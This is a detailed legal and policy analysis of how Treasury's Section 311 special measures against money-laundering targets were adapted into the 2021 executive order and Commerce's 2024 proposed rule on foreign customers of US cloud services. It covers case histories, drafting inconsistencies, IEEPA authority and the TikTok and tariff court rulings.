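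In November, finews.ch's *High Noon bei MBaer* (2026) reported that MBaer had almost used up its shareholders' equity by setting aside about 77 million Swiss francs, nearly 67 million of it for the wind-down. The auditors saw a danger that the bank's debts would exceed its assets, but the liquidator and FINMA did not. In December, finews.com's *MBaer* (2026) reported that the outlook for shareholders had improved, but that the liquidation plan ran until 2035. In June, FinCEN still listed its ban as a proposal. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell expected the ban to have little practical effect because the bank was already in liquidation.

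### Huione Group, 2025

Huione, a financial conglomerate in Phnom Penh, was much harder to close. It ran a payments company, a cryptocurrency exchange and Haowang Guarantee, an online marketplace where merchants sold money laundering services and equipment for scams. The equipment included electronic shackles for workers held in scam compounds.

FinCEN proposed a ban on Huione on 1 May 2025 and issued the final rule on 15 October, effective 17 November. In that rule, FinCEN (2025) estimated that Huione had received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025, including $37.6 million from North Korean hacking and about $300 million from online scams. These two amounts are less than a tenth of the total, and FinCEN relied partly on non-public information, so outsiders cannot check most of the estimate.

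Huione Pay, the payments company, replied through a US law firm that it was independent of the group and had hired consultants to fix its compliance problems. FinCEN extended the 30-day comment period by 14 days but refused a further extension, partly because it believed large-scale laundering was continuing. FinCEN also noted that Huione Pay had offered no evidence of its independence.

Huione kept operating after the proposal, whereas ABLV had quickly collapsed. The blockchain analysis company Global Ledger found that wallets linked to Huione took part in more than $10 billion of transactions between 1 May and 17 June 2025 in the dollar-linked cryptocurrency Tether alone, although this total may include legitimate transactions. Users can pass tokens from wallet to wallet without a correspondent bank, so a threat to close dollar accounts gave them less reason to leave.

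Other companies and governments did more immediate damage to Huione. Cambodia had already revoked Huione Pay's licence in March. Soon after FinCEN's proposal, the messaging app Telegram reportedly banned Haowang Guarantee. Haowang then announced its closure and sent customers to Tudou Guarantee, another illicit marketplace in which it had invested.

Huione Pay also had a replacement, H-Pay, which was incorporated in 2024 and obtained a Cambodian payments licence in June 2025. By November, H-Pay signs hung on Huione Pay's headquarters and several branches, according to FinCEN (2026), and a journalist who called a Huione Pay hotline was told to use the H-Pay app. Depositors eventually rushed to withdraw their money from H-Pay, and in December a note on its headquarters door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". Cambodia's central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026.

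FinCEN estimated that its proposal to add H-Pay and future successors to the ban would affect about 129 US institutions, and that each would need about four hours to add H-Pay to its existing checks. It had no data on the chance of having to identify another successor in a given year, so it assumed 50% when estimating later costs.

### North Korea, 2016

Treasury targeted North Korea again 11 years after Banco Delta Asia, this time with a finding against the whole country. FinCEN made the finding on 27 May 2016, a few months after Congress had told Treasury to consider one, and completed an account ban on 9 November. It alleged that North Korea used state-controlled banks and front companies to pay for nuclear weapons and missiles, and that the country's banks had little or no effective supervision.

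The rule's direct effect was small because sanctions already barred US banks from most business with North Korean banks. It mainly added a duty to guard against indirect access through other foreign banks. In July 2017, FinCEN followed up by proposing a ban on the Bank of Dandong, which it accused of serving as a conduit for North Korea.

North Korea also raised money by stealing cryptocurrency, which it could do without a bank account. A United Nations panel was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, and found that hacking produced roughly half of the country's foreign currency income. Pressure on banks may have pushed North Korea towards theft, or the country may have stolen cryptocurrency simply because it had the opportunity. Either way, a ban on correspondent accounts did not cut it off from foreign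 money. In 2023 and 2024, its hackers were sending stolen cryptocurrency to Huione.

### The proposal on cryptocurrency mixing

FinCEN's proposal of 19 October 2023 on cryptocurrency mixing is the main attempt to use Section 311 to gather information. It was also the first Section 311 proposal to target a class of transactions. A mixer usually has no correspondent account for a US bank to close, so FinCEN chose the first special measure, which requires records and reports.

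If a US cryptocurrency exchange knew or had reason to suspect that a customer had received coins that passed through a foreign mixer, it would have 30 days to report this to FinCEN. The report would include the amount, the wallet addresses, the mixer's name if known, and the customer's name, date of birth and other identifying details. The customer could keep the coins and the account.

FinCEN defined mixing broadly enough to include some practices that people also use for ordinary privacy or security, such as creating a wallet for a single transaction. A broad definition makes the rule harder to evade but also produces reports about many people who have done nothing wrong. Exchanges would have to decide which transactions count as mixing, and FinCEN would have to find the useful reports.

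The comment period closed in January 2024. In June 2026, 32 months after the proposal, FinCEN's list showed neither a final rule nor a withdrawal. FinCEN could have imposed the reporting duty by temporary order while it considered the comments, but chose not to. The proposal has therefore produced no reports that could be used to judge how well an information measure works. A proposal alone also has less effect here than against a bank, because exchanges have no reason to collect and send these details until a rule requires them.

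### Mexican banks and casinos

The first orders under the fentanyl law, issued on 25 June 2025, had much the same effect on two Mexican banks as the proposal had on ABLV. Treasury said that CIBanco, which had more than $7 billion in assets, had processed more than $2.1 million in payments from Mexican companies to Chinese suppliers of chemicals for making fentanyl, and that Intercam had processed more than $1.5 million. It also alleged that a CIBanco employee had knowingly helped open an account to launder $10 million for a Gulf Cartel member. The Mexican government complained that Treasury had shown it no proof of laundering.

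Within two days, Mexican regulators had taken over the management of both banks and the brokerage Vector. FinCEN twice postponed the start of the ban on transfers, eventually to 20 October, which gave the authorities time to move customers elsewhere. Before that date, Intercam had arranged to sell its banking business to a competitor and CIBanco had lost its licence.

In November 2025 FinCEN again turned to Section 311, proposing to restrict transactions involving ten Mexican casinos. According to the legal site LexBlog, FinCEN found that a criminal group ultimately controlled the casinos and used them to launder money for the Sinaloa Cartel. The law firm Davis Polk, in *FinCEN to restrict transactions relating to 10 Mexico-based gambling establishments*, saw the action as a sign of growing cooperation between US and Mexican authorities. That cooperation matters because Mexican regulators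 can close a casino, which FinCEN has no power to do. The measure was still a proposal in June 2026.

### Russian exchanges and payment networks

FinCEN has used the Russia law, section 9714, mostly against cryptocurrency businesses. Its first target, in January 2023, was the exchange Bitzlato. US agents arrested the founder and European police seized the exchange's servers at about the same time, so the order probably contributed little to the shutdown. FinCEN later issued orders against the exchanges PM2BTC, in 2024, and MEXC, in November 2026.

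The A7 Network is a much larger target. In January 2026, it claimed to handle more than 2,000 transactions a day and to have processed the equivalent of $91.5 billion in total, about 13% of Russia's foreign trade for 2025, according to *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). The United States had already sanctioned several A7 companies in August 2025.

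A7 works through companies that Treasury calls sub-agents, which are set up to make its payments look like ordinary trade. Hundreds of these companies keep the names of Russian and other sanctioned customers out of the payment chain, according to MLex's *A7 Network uses 'constellation' of sub-agents to access financial system, US says*. A US bank that looks only for A7's name will miss the payments. FinCEN calculated that the sub-agents handled more than $17 billion between January 2025 and June 2026.

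FinCEN's October 2026 measure therefore targets transfers involving the sub-agents. Section 9714 would have let FinCEN act by order, but it proposed a rule and gave the public 30 days to comment. How well the ban works will depend on how quickly FinCEN and the banks can recognise new sub-agents.

### Closing banks and reducing laundering

Customers who lose one bank can look for another, so a bank's collapse is poor evidence that laundering has fallen. In February 2011, for example, FinCEN proposed a ban on the Lebanese Canadian Bank, which it linked to a drug trafficking network under Ayman Joumaa. When FinCEN named the Lebanese exchange houses Halawi and Kassem Rmeiti two years later, Treasury said the network had turned to them after the earlier US actions. The move may have delayed the traffickers and cost them money, but it did not stop them.

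Official reviews have focused on procedure. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for better coordination between agencies and for guidance on carrying out Section 311. In a 2019 audit, the Treasury inspector general examined the three most recent actions as of September 2016, against Banca Privada d'Andorra, FBME and North Korea, and concluded that FinCEN had met the legal requirements.

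The auditors did find weaknesses in FinCEN's internal procedures. Staff had been working from a draft manual that managers had never formally adopted, and the manual did not explain how to document and approve a decision to drop a case. FinCEN corrected both problems before the audit ended, so the inspector general made no recommendations. The auditors also found that FinCEN had closed six cases without a finding. The reasons they saw for such decisions included that the target had already fixed its weaknesses through legal action and that evidence connecting the laundering to the US financial system was lacking. This suggests that FinCEN rejects some cases, although the public cannot see which ones.

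The inspector general did not measure whether laundering fell. A good test would compare the later payments of a target's former customers with those of similar customers at a bank Treasury had not targeted. Public blockchains make part of this possible, as Global Ledger's work on Huione shows. But ordinary banks' records are confidential and spread across many countries, and the customers worth following often use shell companies that they can replace.

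Latvia offers some of the better evidence for a wider effect. After ABLV collapsed, the country barred its banks from serving certain kinds of shell company, and foreign customers' share of bank deposits fell sharply. That share had been falling before 2018, so FinCEN's proposal cannot explain the whole decline. The deposit figures also do not show how much of the money moved to banks in other countries.

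## How the design was rewritten for cloud services

The 2021 order keeps most of Section 311's structure but applies it to hacking instead of money laundering. Section 2 of the order contains the special measures, and Commerce's 2024 proposal would implement them through § 7.307. Providers have no duties under the order until Commerce issues final rules. Commerce has not issued any, so it has never imposed a special measure on a cloud account.

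The table compares the two cloud texts with the statute that FinCEN applies to banks.

| | Section 311 | Section 2 of the 2021 order | § 7.307 of the 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Foreign countries, foreign financial institutions, classes of transactions, types of account | Foreign countries and foreign persons | Same as the order |
| Test | Reasonable grounds for concluding that the target is of primary money laundering concern | Reasonable grounds for concluding that a country has "any significant number" of offending sellers or users, or that a person has a "pattern of conduct" | The order's two tests, plus a general test in different words |
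| Factors for the finding | Seven for countries, three for other targets | Three for countries, four for persons | Same as the order |
| Consultation on the finding | State, Justice | State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence | Same as the order |
| Measures | Four information duties; a ban or conditions on accounts | A ban or conditions on accounts, either for a country or for a person | Same as the order |
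| Considerations when choosing a measure | Action by other countries; competitive disadvantage; payment systems and legitimate business; national security and foreign policy | Competitive disadvantage; legitimate business; national security, law enforcement investigations and foreign policy | The order's list, plus supply chains and public health or safety |
| Form | A regulation for a ban; an order or regulation for an information duty | One set of rules for the whole system; no fixed form for each finding | A written determination for each target |
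| Duration | 120 days for an order; no limit for a regulation | No limit | 365 days, renewable |
| Notice to Congress | Within 10 days, to the House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees | None for individual measures | Within 10 days, to the House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce committees |

### Wording that carried over

Several of the statute's phrases reappear in the White House text with little or no change.

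| Subject | Section 311 | 2021 order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for a finding | "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" | "reasonable grounds exist for concluding" |
| Legal assistance | "a mutual legal assistance treaty with that jurisdiction" | "a mutual legal assistance treaty with that foreign jurisdiction" |
| Honest use | "used for legitimate business purposes in the jurisdiction" | "used for legitimate business purposes in the jurisdiction" |
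| Cost to US firms | "a significant competitive disadvantage, including any undue cost or burden" | "a significant competitive disadvantage, including any undue cost or burden" |
| Exclusion | "prohibit, or impose conditions upon, the opening or maintaining" | "prohibit or impose conditions on the opening or maintaining" |

Both texts also let the Secretary act against an account that merely "involves" the target. In banking, this lets Treasury pursue indirect access through another foreign bank. In the cloud version, if Commerce named a reseller that was buying servers through a second reseller's account, it could restrict that account too.

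The order words one factor much as Section 311 does, but changes its subject from how broad a special measure should be to whether one is needed at all. Under Section 311, Treasury must consider how far action against a particular bank, rather than the whole country, would be enough to guard against financial crime. Under the order, Commerce must consider how far "actions short of" a special measure would be enough. A foreign reseller could therefore argue that a warning or a promise to check its customers would be enough, whereas the statute's list of factors gives a foreign bank no basis for such an argument.

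Commerce officials evidently went back to the statute when they wrote § 7.307 three years later, because their proposal contains statutory language that the order lacks. In both the statute and the proposal, the factors for a finding are "potentially relevant". The statute's first heading, "International counter-money laundering requirements", becomes "International counter-malicious cyber-enabled activity requirements". The clause preserving the Secretary's other powers and the duty to notify Congress within ten days are nearly identical to those in the statute.

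The clearest sign that § 7.307 was adapted from Section 311 is the heading of § 7.307(c), which refers to finding foreign countries or persons "to be of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern". Unlike "primary money laundering concern" in Section 311, the phrase has no legal function, because it appears in § 7.307 only in the heading and the Secretary never has to decide whether a target fits it.

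The same heading also refers to "information to be considered", but the paragraph below it covers only which agencies the Secretary must consult. The statute puts both the consultation duty and the factors in subsection (c), while the proposal moves the factors to paragraph (b). Most likely, someone started from the statute, moved the factors and left the old heading in place.

Officials have said little about how the order draws on Section 311. The order does not mention it. The only official text that does is the 2021 notice in which the Department of Commerce first asked for comments. In question 13, the department asked how the cloud industry differed from industries with "similar regulatory frameworks", and gave FinCEN's "311 Special Measure regulations" as one of two examples. The department thus acknowledged a resemblance, but did not say that the drafters of the order worked from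 Section 311.

In 2024 the Department of Commerce said it had looked to "a variety of sources" for the special measures, but it named only OFAC's sanctions procedures. Unlike OFAC's blocking sanctions, § 7.307 would not freeze anyone's property. Its wording is better evidence of the design's origin than Commerce's explanation, and leaves little doubt that the design came from Section 311.

### Who Commerce could name

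Commerce could name a foreign country or a foreign person. The order defines a country to include a territory or region within one, and even a place whose rulers no other government has recognised, so Commerce could make a finding about a breakaway province without naming the state around it. A foreign person can be a company, an organisation or an individual. Treasury has no equivalent power over individuals under Section 311, which lets it name a foreign bank but not one of the bank's customers.

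Unlike FinCEN, Commerce has no power over classes of transactions or types of account. It could not make a finding against all free trial accounts, for example, or all servers that foreigners rent with cryptocurrency. FinCEN used its power over classes of transactions when it proposed reporting on cryptocurrency mixing in general.

The conduct must be "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which the order defines as activities that seek to compromise or impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them, unless US law authorises the activity. This covers breaking into a company's email or flooding its website with traffic until it fails. It probably does not cover a fraudulent online shop that takes payments and never sends the goods, even if the shop runs on a US server and seriously harms its victims.

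### A reseller with a "pattern of conduct"

The order replaces the undefined status in Section 311 with two tests that are more concrete. For a foreign person, Commerce needs reasonable grounds to conclude that the person "has established a pattern of conduct" of either offering US cloud services that are used for hacking or "directly obtaining" such services for hacking.

Suppose a reseller, R, in a small country rents servers from a US provider and resells them to 2,000 customers. Over 18 months, investigators trace five break-ins at US companies to servers R ordered. Whenever the US provider forwards a complaint, R shuts down the server. But R asks new customers only for an email address, so the hackers return under other names.

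Commerce would have a good case against R, which has repeatedly offered US services that hackers then used. The test does not require R to have known about the hacking or wanted it, so even a reseller that was only careless can meet it.

The Secretary would then have to consider the factors. Nearly all of R's customers may be ordinary businesses, which counts in its favour. R might also offer to verify its customers from now on. If the Secretary decided that this was not enough, Commerce could ban R from holding accounts with US providers, or let it keep its account on condition that it identify every customer.

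The case would be weaker if hackers had used R's servers only once, because a single incident is not usually a pattern. But one campaign can involve many servers, as the SolarWinds attack did. Neither the order nor the proposal gives a minimum number of incidents or explains how to count them.

The test fits resellers better than hackers. Commerce has to make its finding about a particular person. As Glenn Gerstell pointed out in the debate over surveillance powers, investigators often do not know who leased a server. They can usually find out which reseller ordered it, though. A hacker who rents through a reseller also does not obtain the service "directly", so on a literal reading only the reseller meets the test.

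The factors for persons show the same emphasis. Only one of the four, the extent to which a person uses US services for hacking, clearly applies to someone who rents servers for their own use. The factors on legitimate business and on milder action both refer to a person "offering" US cloud services. Suppose a foreign engineering firm runs its design software on US servers, and a few employees use the same account to break into competitors' networks. The listed factors for the finding do not include the firm's legitimate business, but the Secretary could still consider it as other relevant information and would have to consider it when choosing a measure.

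### A country with "any significant number" of offenders

A country meets the test if it has "any significant number" of foreign persons who offer US cloud services used for hacking, or who directly obtain them for hacking. Neither text defines a significant number.

Suppose country K has 40 resellers of US cloud services, and 50,000 people and companies there rent directly from US providers. Hackers have used servers from six of the resellers (15%), but only 300 of the direct customers (0.6%) are hackers.

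Whether 300 is a significant number depends on how Commerce measures it. It is a tiny share of K's customers, but the raw number could look alarming. If Commerce used raw numbers, the countries most at risk would be those with the most cloud customers, including friendly ones. Commerce could also consider the damage, since three skilled hackers may matter more than 300 incompetent ones, though the word "number" fits that approach badly.

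The Secretary must consider three country factors: evidence that hackers obtained US services from sellers in K, how far K is a source of hacking, and whether K has a legal assistance treaty with the United States and cooperates in practice. These leave out most of the conditions on Treasury's longer list, such as secrecy, weak supervision and official corruption. A country can improve its position under Section 311 by changing its laws, as Ukraine did in 2003. But if K passed a strict computer crime law, Commerce would not have to consider it unless the Secretary thought it relevant.

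If Commerce based its finding on the six resellers, it could ban accounts for "any foreign person located in" K. The ban would cover all 50,000 direct customers and the 34 resellers with clean records. It would also cover foreigners living in K, except US citizens and US permanent residents. A citizen of K who lived elsewhere would keep her account.

Commerce could choose conditions instead of a ban, such as stricter identity checks for customers in K. In 2021 it asked whether to apply the country measure to particular people within a country rather than to everyone there. The proposal repeats the order's wording and leaves the question open.

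Either version would require US providers to know where their customers are. In 2021, Commerce asked providers what tools they had for this, which suggests it was not sure. An internet address gives a rough location, but a hacker can connect through a server in another country. A hospital in K has no reason to do that, so a ban that relied on internet addresses could block the hospital without blocking the hacker.

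### From information measures to universal identity checks

The biggest omission from the cloud version is the set of four information measures. Both of Commerce's special measures restrict accounts.

The order moves information gathering to section 1, which calls for identity checks on all foreign customers, whether or not anyone suspects them. This is probably because cloud providers, unlike US banks, often do not identify their direct customers. Treasury therefore needs extra information only about accounts linked to a suspect target, but a cloud provider can do little to enforce a ban on a particular foreign person, or on everyone in a particular country, if it cannot tell which accounts belong to them.

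This change spreads the burden over every foreign customer and leaves Commerce with fewer options once it has made a finding. Commerce could recover some of those options by setting conditions. For example, it could let R keep its account if R gave the US provider a monthly list of its customers, much like Section 311's duty to identify the users of a payable-through account. Having fewer options may not matter much, since no information measure under Section 311 has ever reached a final rule.

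Under the proposal, a cloud provider with a strong programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The exemption would not cover special measures, and Commerce could revoke it to impose one.

### Other countries and other agencies

Under Section 311, Treasury must consider whether other countries are taking similar action, but the order does not require Commerce to do so. The omission is a little surprising, because a customer that US providers turn away may be able to rent a similar server from a foreign company.

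The drafters added the effect on law enforcement investigations as a consideration, presumably because closing a hacker's server can also stop investigators from watching it. The 2024 proposal added effects on US supply chains and serious effects on public health or safety, which suit a service that factories and hospitals use to run their systems.

The agencies to be consulted also changed. When Treasury chooses a measure, it consults agencies that include the regulators of US financial institutions. Commerce would consult the Treasury, the State Department and four agencies responsible for defence, law enforcement, homeland security and intelligence. None of the six oversees cloud companies as a bank regulator oversees banks, so none has the job of warning Commerce that a measure would be hard for providers to carry out.

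### Exclusion without a new regulation

Treasury has to write a new regulation for each foreign bank it cuts off under Section 311. Under the order, Commerce would go through public comment once, to set up the system, and could then exclude each target with a written finding.

Section 7.307 sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary opens an evaluation, either on the department's own initiative or after a referral from another agency or a US cloud provider.
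2. Commerce gathers evidence and consults the other agencies.
3. The Secretary decides whether the target meets one of the two tests and, if so, which measure to impose.
4. Commerce publishes an unclassified determination that summarises the evaluation.

The target has no right to comment at any of these stages. R would probably first learn of the case when the determination appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. But a US provider could start the process, and § 7.307 does not bar it from referring a foreign reseller that competes with it.

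The cloud version allows exclusion without a regulation, which makes it closer to section 9714 than to Section 311. Section 9714, which Congress enacted 18 days before Trump signed the order, covers only Russian illicit finance, whereas the cloud version would cover hackers and resellers anywhere abroad.

A fast procedure is easier to justify for cloud services than for most banks. A comment period would give a hacker weeks to move to another server and destroy the evidence, which is the problem the order set out to solve. It would also be less useful, because a hacker is unlikely to submit comments. The argument for speed is weaker when the target is a reseller with 2,000 customers and a fixed address, or an entire country.

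Commerce added one safeguard that Section 311 lacks. Under § 7.307, each special measure would expire after 365 days unless the department published a notice finding that it "remains necessary". The order itself sets no time limit, and Commerce had asked for views on duration in 2021. The Section 311 rule against Banco Delta Asia, by contrast, stayed in force for 13 years. However, Commerce could renew a measure any number of times, and the proposal does not require it to hear from the target first.

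### The gap in the country measure

A finding about a country can rest on its resellers or its direct users. But the country measure applies only to a place "found to have any significant number of foreign persons offering" US cloud services that are used for hacking. The measure does not mention direct users.

In K's case, Commerce could conclude from the 300 hackers with direct accounts that the country met the test but, on a literal reading, could not restrict accounts there. It would have to make separate findings against the 300 individuals, many of whom would have rented servers under false names. The gap matters because a country could shelter many hackers without having any resellers.

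The mismatch seems more likely to be an oversight than a deliberate choice. The drafters may have thought a ban on everyone in a country is easier to justify when its resellers do not check their customers than when it merely has many hackers. But then it is hard to see why they included direct users in the test. Commerce repeated the mismatch in § 7.307 and in its summary of the order, so the 2024 proposal would not have fixed it.

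The same clause is also too broad. After referring to people located in the named country, it covers accounts that a US provider opens or maintains "for or on behalf of a foreign person". Read literally, this would let Commerce use a finding against the named country to restrict an account for a foreigner in any country. The proposed rule omits the word "such", but Commerce's summary refers to "such a foreign person", which ties the clause back to the named country and is surely what the drafters meant.

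### Three start dates

The proposal gives conflicting answers on when a special measure would begin:

- in the preamble, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication;
- under § 7.307(a)(4), Commerce imposes the measure as soon as the Secretary issues the determination;
- under § 7.307(a)(6), providers do not have to carry out a measure until 180 days after the determination.

If Commerce issued and published a determination against R on 1 March, the measure would begin on 1 March, 31 March or 28 August, depending on which passage a provider followed. The first and last dates can be reconciled if the measure takes legal effect at once but binds providers only after 180 days, though this reading leaves the 30-day date with no role.

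The longest delay would do the most damage because it would give R and its customers almost six months to find other servers. The 365-day limit also runs from the date of the determination, so the measure would bind providers for only about 185 days before Commerce had to renew it.

The 180-day period in § 7.307 probably comes from a misreading of the order. Section 2(e) of the order bars Commerce from imposing any special measure until 180 days after it issues final rules on identity checks. This delay occurs once, when the system starts, and would give providers time to collect the customer records they need. Under § 7.307, the delay applies again to each new target.

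### Smaller inconsistencies

Section 7.307 opens with a general test that does not match the two specific ones. Under paragraph (a)(1), Commerce needs reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign country or person "is conducting" malicious cyber activities using US cloud services. R has only sold servers to people who conducted such activities, so it would meet the "pattern of conduct" test but arguably not the general one, even though resellers were a main reason for the order.

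The texts also differ on which accounts they cover. The order's measure against a person covers accounts opened or maintained "in the United States". In 2021 Commerce asked whether this phrase referred to the customer's location or the server's. The proposal omits the phrase, so a ban on R would also cover servers in Frankfurt that R rented from a US company. But the proposal does not treat a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider, so the ban would not bind the company's German subsidiary if R rented similar servers in Frankfurt from it instead.

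The order's definition of an account may leave another gap. It defines an account as a formal business relationship "in which details of such transactions are recorded". On a strict reading, a provider that rented servers for cryptocurrency and kept no records would have no accounts for Commerce to restrict. A court would probably reject that reading because it would exempt the providers most useful to hackers.

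Commerce could correct its own mistakes, including the start dates and the general test, in a final rule. The gap in the country measure and the definition of an account come from the order, so they are harder for Commerce to correct alone.

### The status of both texts in December 2026

The order gave Commerce 180 days, until 18 July 2021, to propose rules. The law firm Steptoe told clients that the order did not take effect immediately and that the new administration might delay it. Commerce missed the deadline. On 24 September 2021 it published the notice asking for views, with 15 numbered questions, and received 21 comments.

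The proposal itself took much longer. The Biden administration's plan for carrying out its National Cybersecurity Strategy committed Commerce to publishing a proposal, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national policies. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which called for identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, described the AI order as building on the 2021 order. BIS published a single proposal for both orders on 29 January 2024, two and a half years after the original deadline, and took comments until 29 April. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby group, urged the government in its comment to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

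Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but left his own 2021 cloud order in place, and it was still in force in 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March, extended by a year the national emergency on which the cloud order depends. It lists the cloud order among the steps presidents have taken under that emergency, and describes only Biden's order as revoked. The proposal's special measures therefore still have an order behind them, but its AI reports and its checks by foreign resellers do not.

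Commerce has neither finalized nor replaced the proposal. ETO's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still lists it as a proposed rule. Commerce classed the proposal as a significant regulatory action, so the White House would normally review the final version before publication. In late October 2026, the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 173 rules awaiting that review, and the cloud rule was not among them.

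The list is only modest evidence that no final rule is close. It also omitted the rule on remote access to advanced chips, which BIS released less than a month later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

The evidence that Commerce has never imposed a cloud special measure is firmer. The order forbids such a measure until 180 days after Commerce issues final rules on identity checks, which it has not done. Even if Commerce had issued the rules on 1 December 2026, it could not have acted against R or K before 30 May 2027.

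The remote access rule does not fill the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule works through export licences for chips rather than findings about named targets. Whether a data centre needs a licence depends partly on where its customers or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered, and Commerce does not have to show that any of them has done anything wrong.

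## Legal authority and review by the courts

Congress authorised Treasury's special measures in Section 311 but has never passed an equivalent law for cloud accounts. The cloud version relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. If Commerce banned a foreign customer from US cloud services, it could face the question of whether Congress gave the president this power, which Treasury avoids. The customer would also have fewer chances than a foreign bank to see and answer the evidence.

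### A permanent law and a yearly emergency

Trump's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) relies on a national emergency that President Barack Obama declared over foreign hacking in Executive Order 13694 in April 2015. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, as Trump did with this one in March 2026. Without a renewal, Commerce would lose its authority to impose cloud special measures. A president could also revoke the 2021 order at any time, whereas only Congress can repeal Section 311.

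The need to renew an emergency rarely limits a president. U.S. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis.

Whether a company can challenge a restriction in court depends partly on who wrote the legal tests. Congress told Treasury which factors to consider before it names a bank, so a bank can argue in court that Treasury ignored one. IEEPA has no factors for hacking, so the White House wrote them in an executive order. Trump added a clause under which the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a foreign reseller could not sue simply because Commerce had ignored the order. The reseller would have a better case if Commerce put the factors into a regulation, as § 7.307 would, because agencies must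 follow their own regulations.

### What IEEPA permits

Before using IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mostly from abroad, and declare an emergency over it. The president can then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

A server rental fits this language fairly easily. A foreign customer has a contractual right to use the machine and often owns the data on it. If Commerce ordered a US provider to close the account, it would be prohibiting a transaction involving those interests. Identity checks fit slightly less easily, because a provider may have to question American customers to find out which customers are foreign.

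Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate personal communications that involve no transfer of "anything of value", or the import and export of "informational materials" such as films, photographs, artworks and news feeds, as Manire explained for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. The second exception comes from the Berman Amendment of 1988, which bars the president from regulating such materials even indirectly, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Marland v. Trump*.

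### The TikTok and WeChat rulings

In 2020 federal judges applied these exceptions to a ban that included server hosting. On 6 August President Trump issued IEEPA orders against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. He relied on a separate emergency, declared in May 2019, over technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries (*TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The Commerce Department then published lists of the transactions it would prohibit. US app stores would have to drop the apps first, and US companies would later have to stop providing TikTok with internet hosting and other services it needed to run in the United States.

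The government argued that it was regulating transactions between businesses, not what users said to each other (Department of Justice, *Memorandum in Opposition to TikTok*). Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania disagreed on 30 October 2020 in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by three TikTok creators. Without hosting and the other services, Americans could no longer have exchanged videos on the app. According to ASIL Insights (2021), Beetlestone found that the government had ignored the word "indirectly" in the statute. She also compared TikTok's videos to the films and artworks that IEEPA protects (Goldman, *Another Court Rejects Trump's Censorial Anti-TikTok EO*).

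Judge Carl Nichols in Washington had blocked the app store ban in September, and on 7 December he blocked the rest. He considered Commerce's aims, which included stopping the export of users' data to China and the import of propaganda, according to a passage quoted in *Court Again Enjoins Anti-TikTok Executive Order*. Nichols concluded that Commerce was using business contracts to control the flow of informational materials. He also rejected the government's argument that the exception does not apply to cyber-espionage, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*.

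A California judge blocked the WeChat ban on constitutional grounds. WeChat's US users, many of whom relied on it to communicate in Chinese, had raised serious questions about whether the ban violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

These were all preliminary rulings, in which a judge decides whether to suspend a measure while the case continues. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled, so the decisions are useful guides but do not bind other courts.

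### Could refusing a server break the same rules?

Suppose Commerce bans a hacker who rents a US server to control infected computers. Neither exception is likely to help the hacker. The hacker is paying for computing power, and even a free trial provides something of value. Commerce would be trying to stop break-ins, regardless of what words or pictures passed through the server.

A ban on R, the foreign reseller with 2,000 customers, would be harder to defend. One of those customers might be an exiled newspaper with American readers. If R lost its US account, the newspaper's website would go offline until the paper found another host. Commerce could not defend the ban merely by arguing that it regulates a contract between two businesses, because that argument failed in the TikTok cases.

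Commerce would probably win this case too. Nichols's reasoning would still favour it, because stopping R's hackers has nothing to do with the newspaper's articles. Beetlestone paid more attention to the effect on users, which would help the newspaper. But the TikTok ban would have shut down a service with more than 100 million US users, while the newspaper could move to another host.

A ban on everyone in a country is more open to legal challenge than a ban on one reseller. Every publisher there would lose its US servers at once, and none could regain access by changing resellers. Commerce could exempt publishers and messaging services, though some hackers would then pose as publishers.

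### What the tariff ruling means for cloud accounts

In *Learning Resources*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied mainly on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority replied that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress names tariffs expressly when it wants to authorise them.

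The ruling leaves the main cloud power intact. The majority gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA allows, and cited a 1995 order against people who threatened to disrupt the Middle East peace process. Ordering a US provider to close R's account is the same kind of action. Ordering it to keep the account only if R identifies its customers also looks like ordinary regulation. But Commerce could not use IEEPA to tax foreign cloud customers, and charging a large fee for permission to rent US servers would be legally risky for the same reason.

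The justices said they were not setting the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so a challenger could still argue that a broad cloud rule goes too far. Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorisation from Congress for a power of vast economic or political importance, and refused to exempt emergency laws from it.

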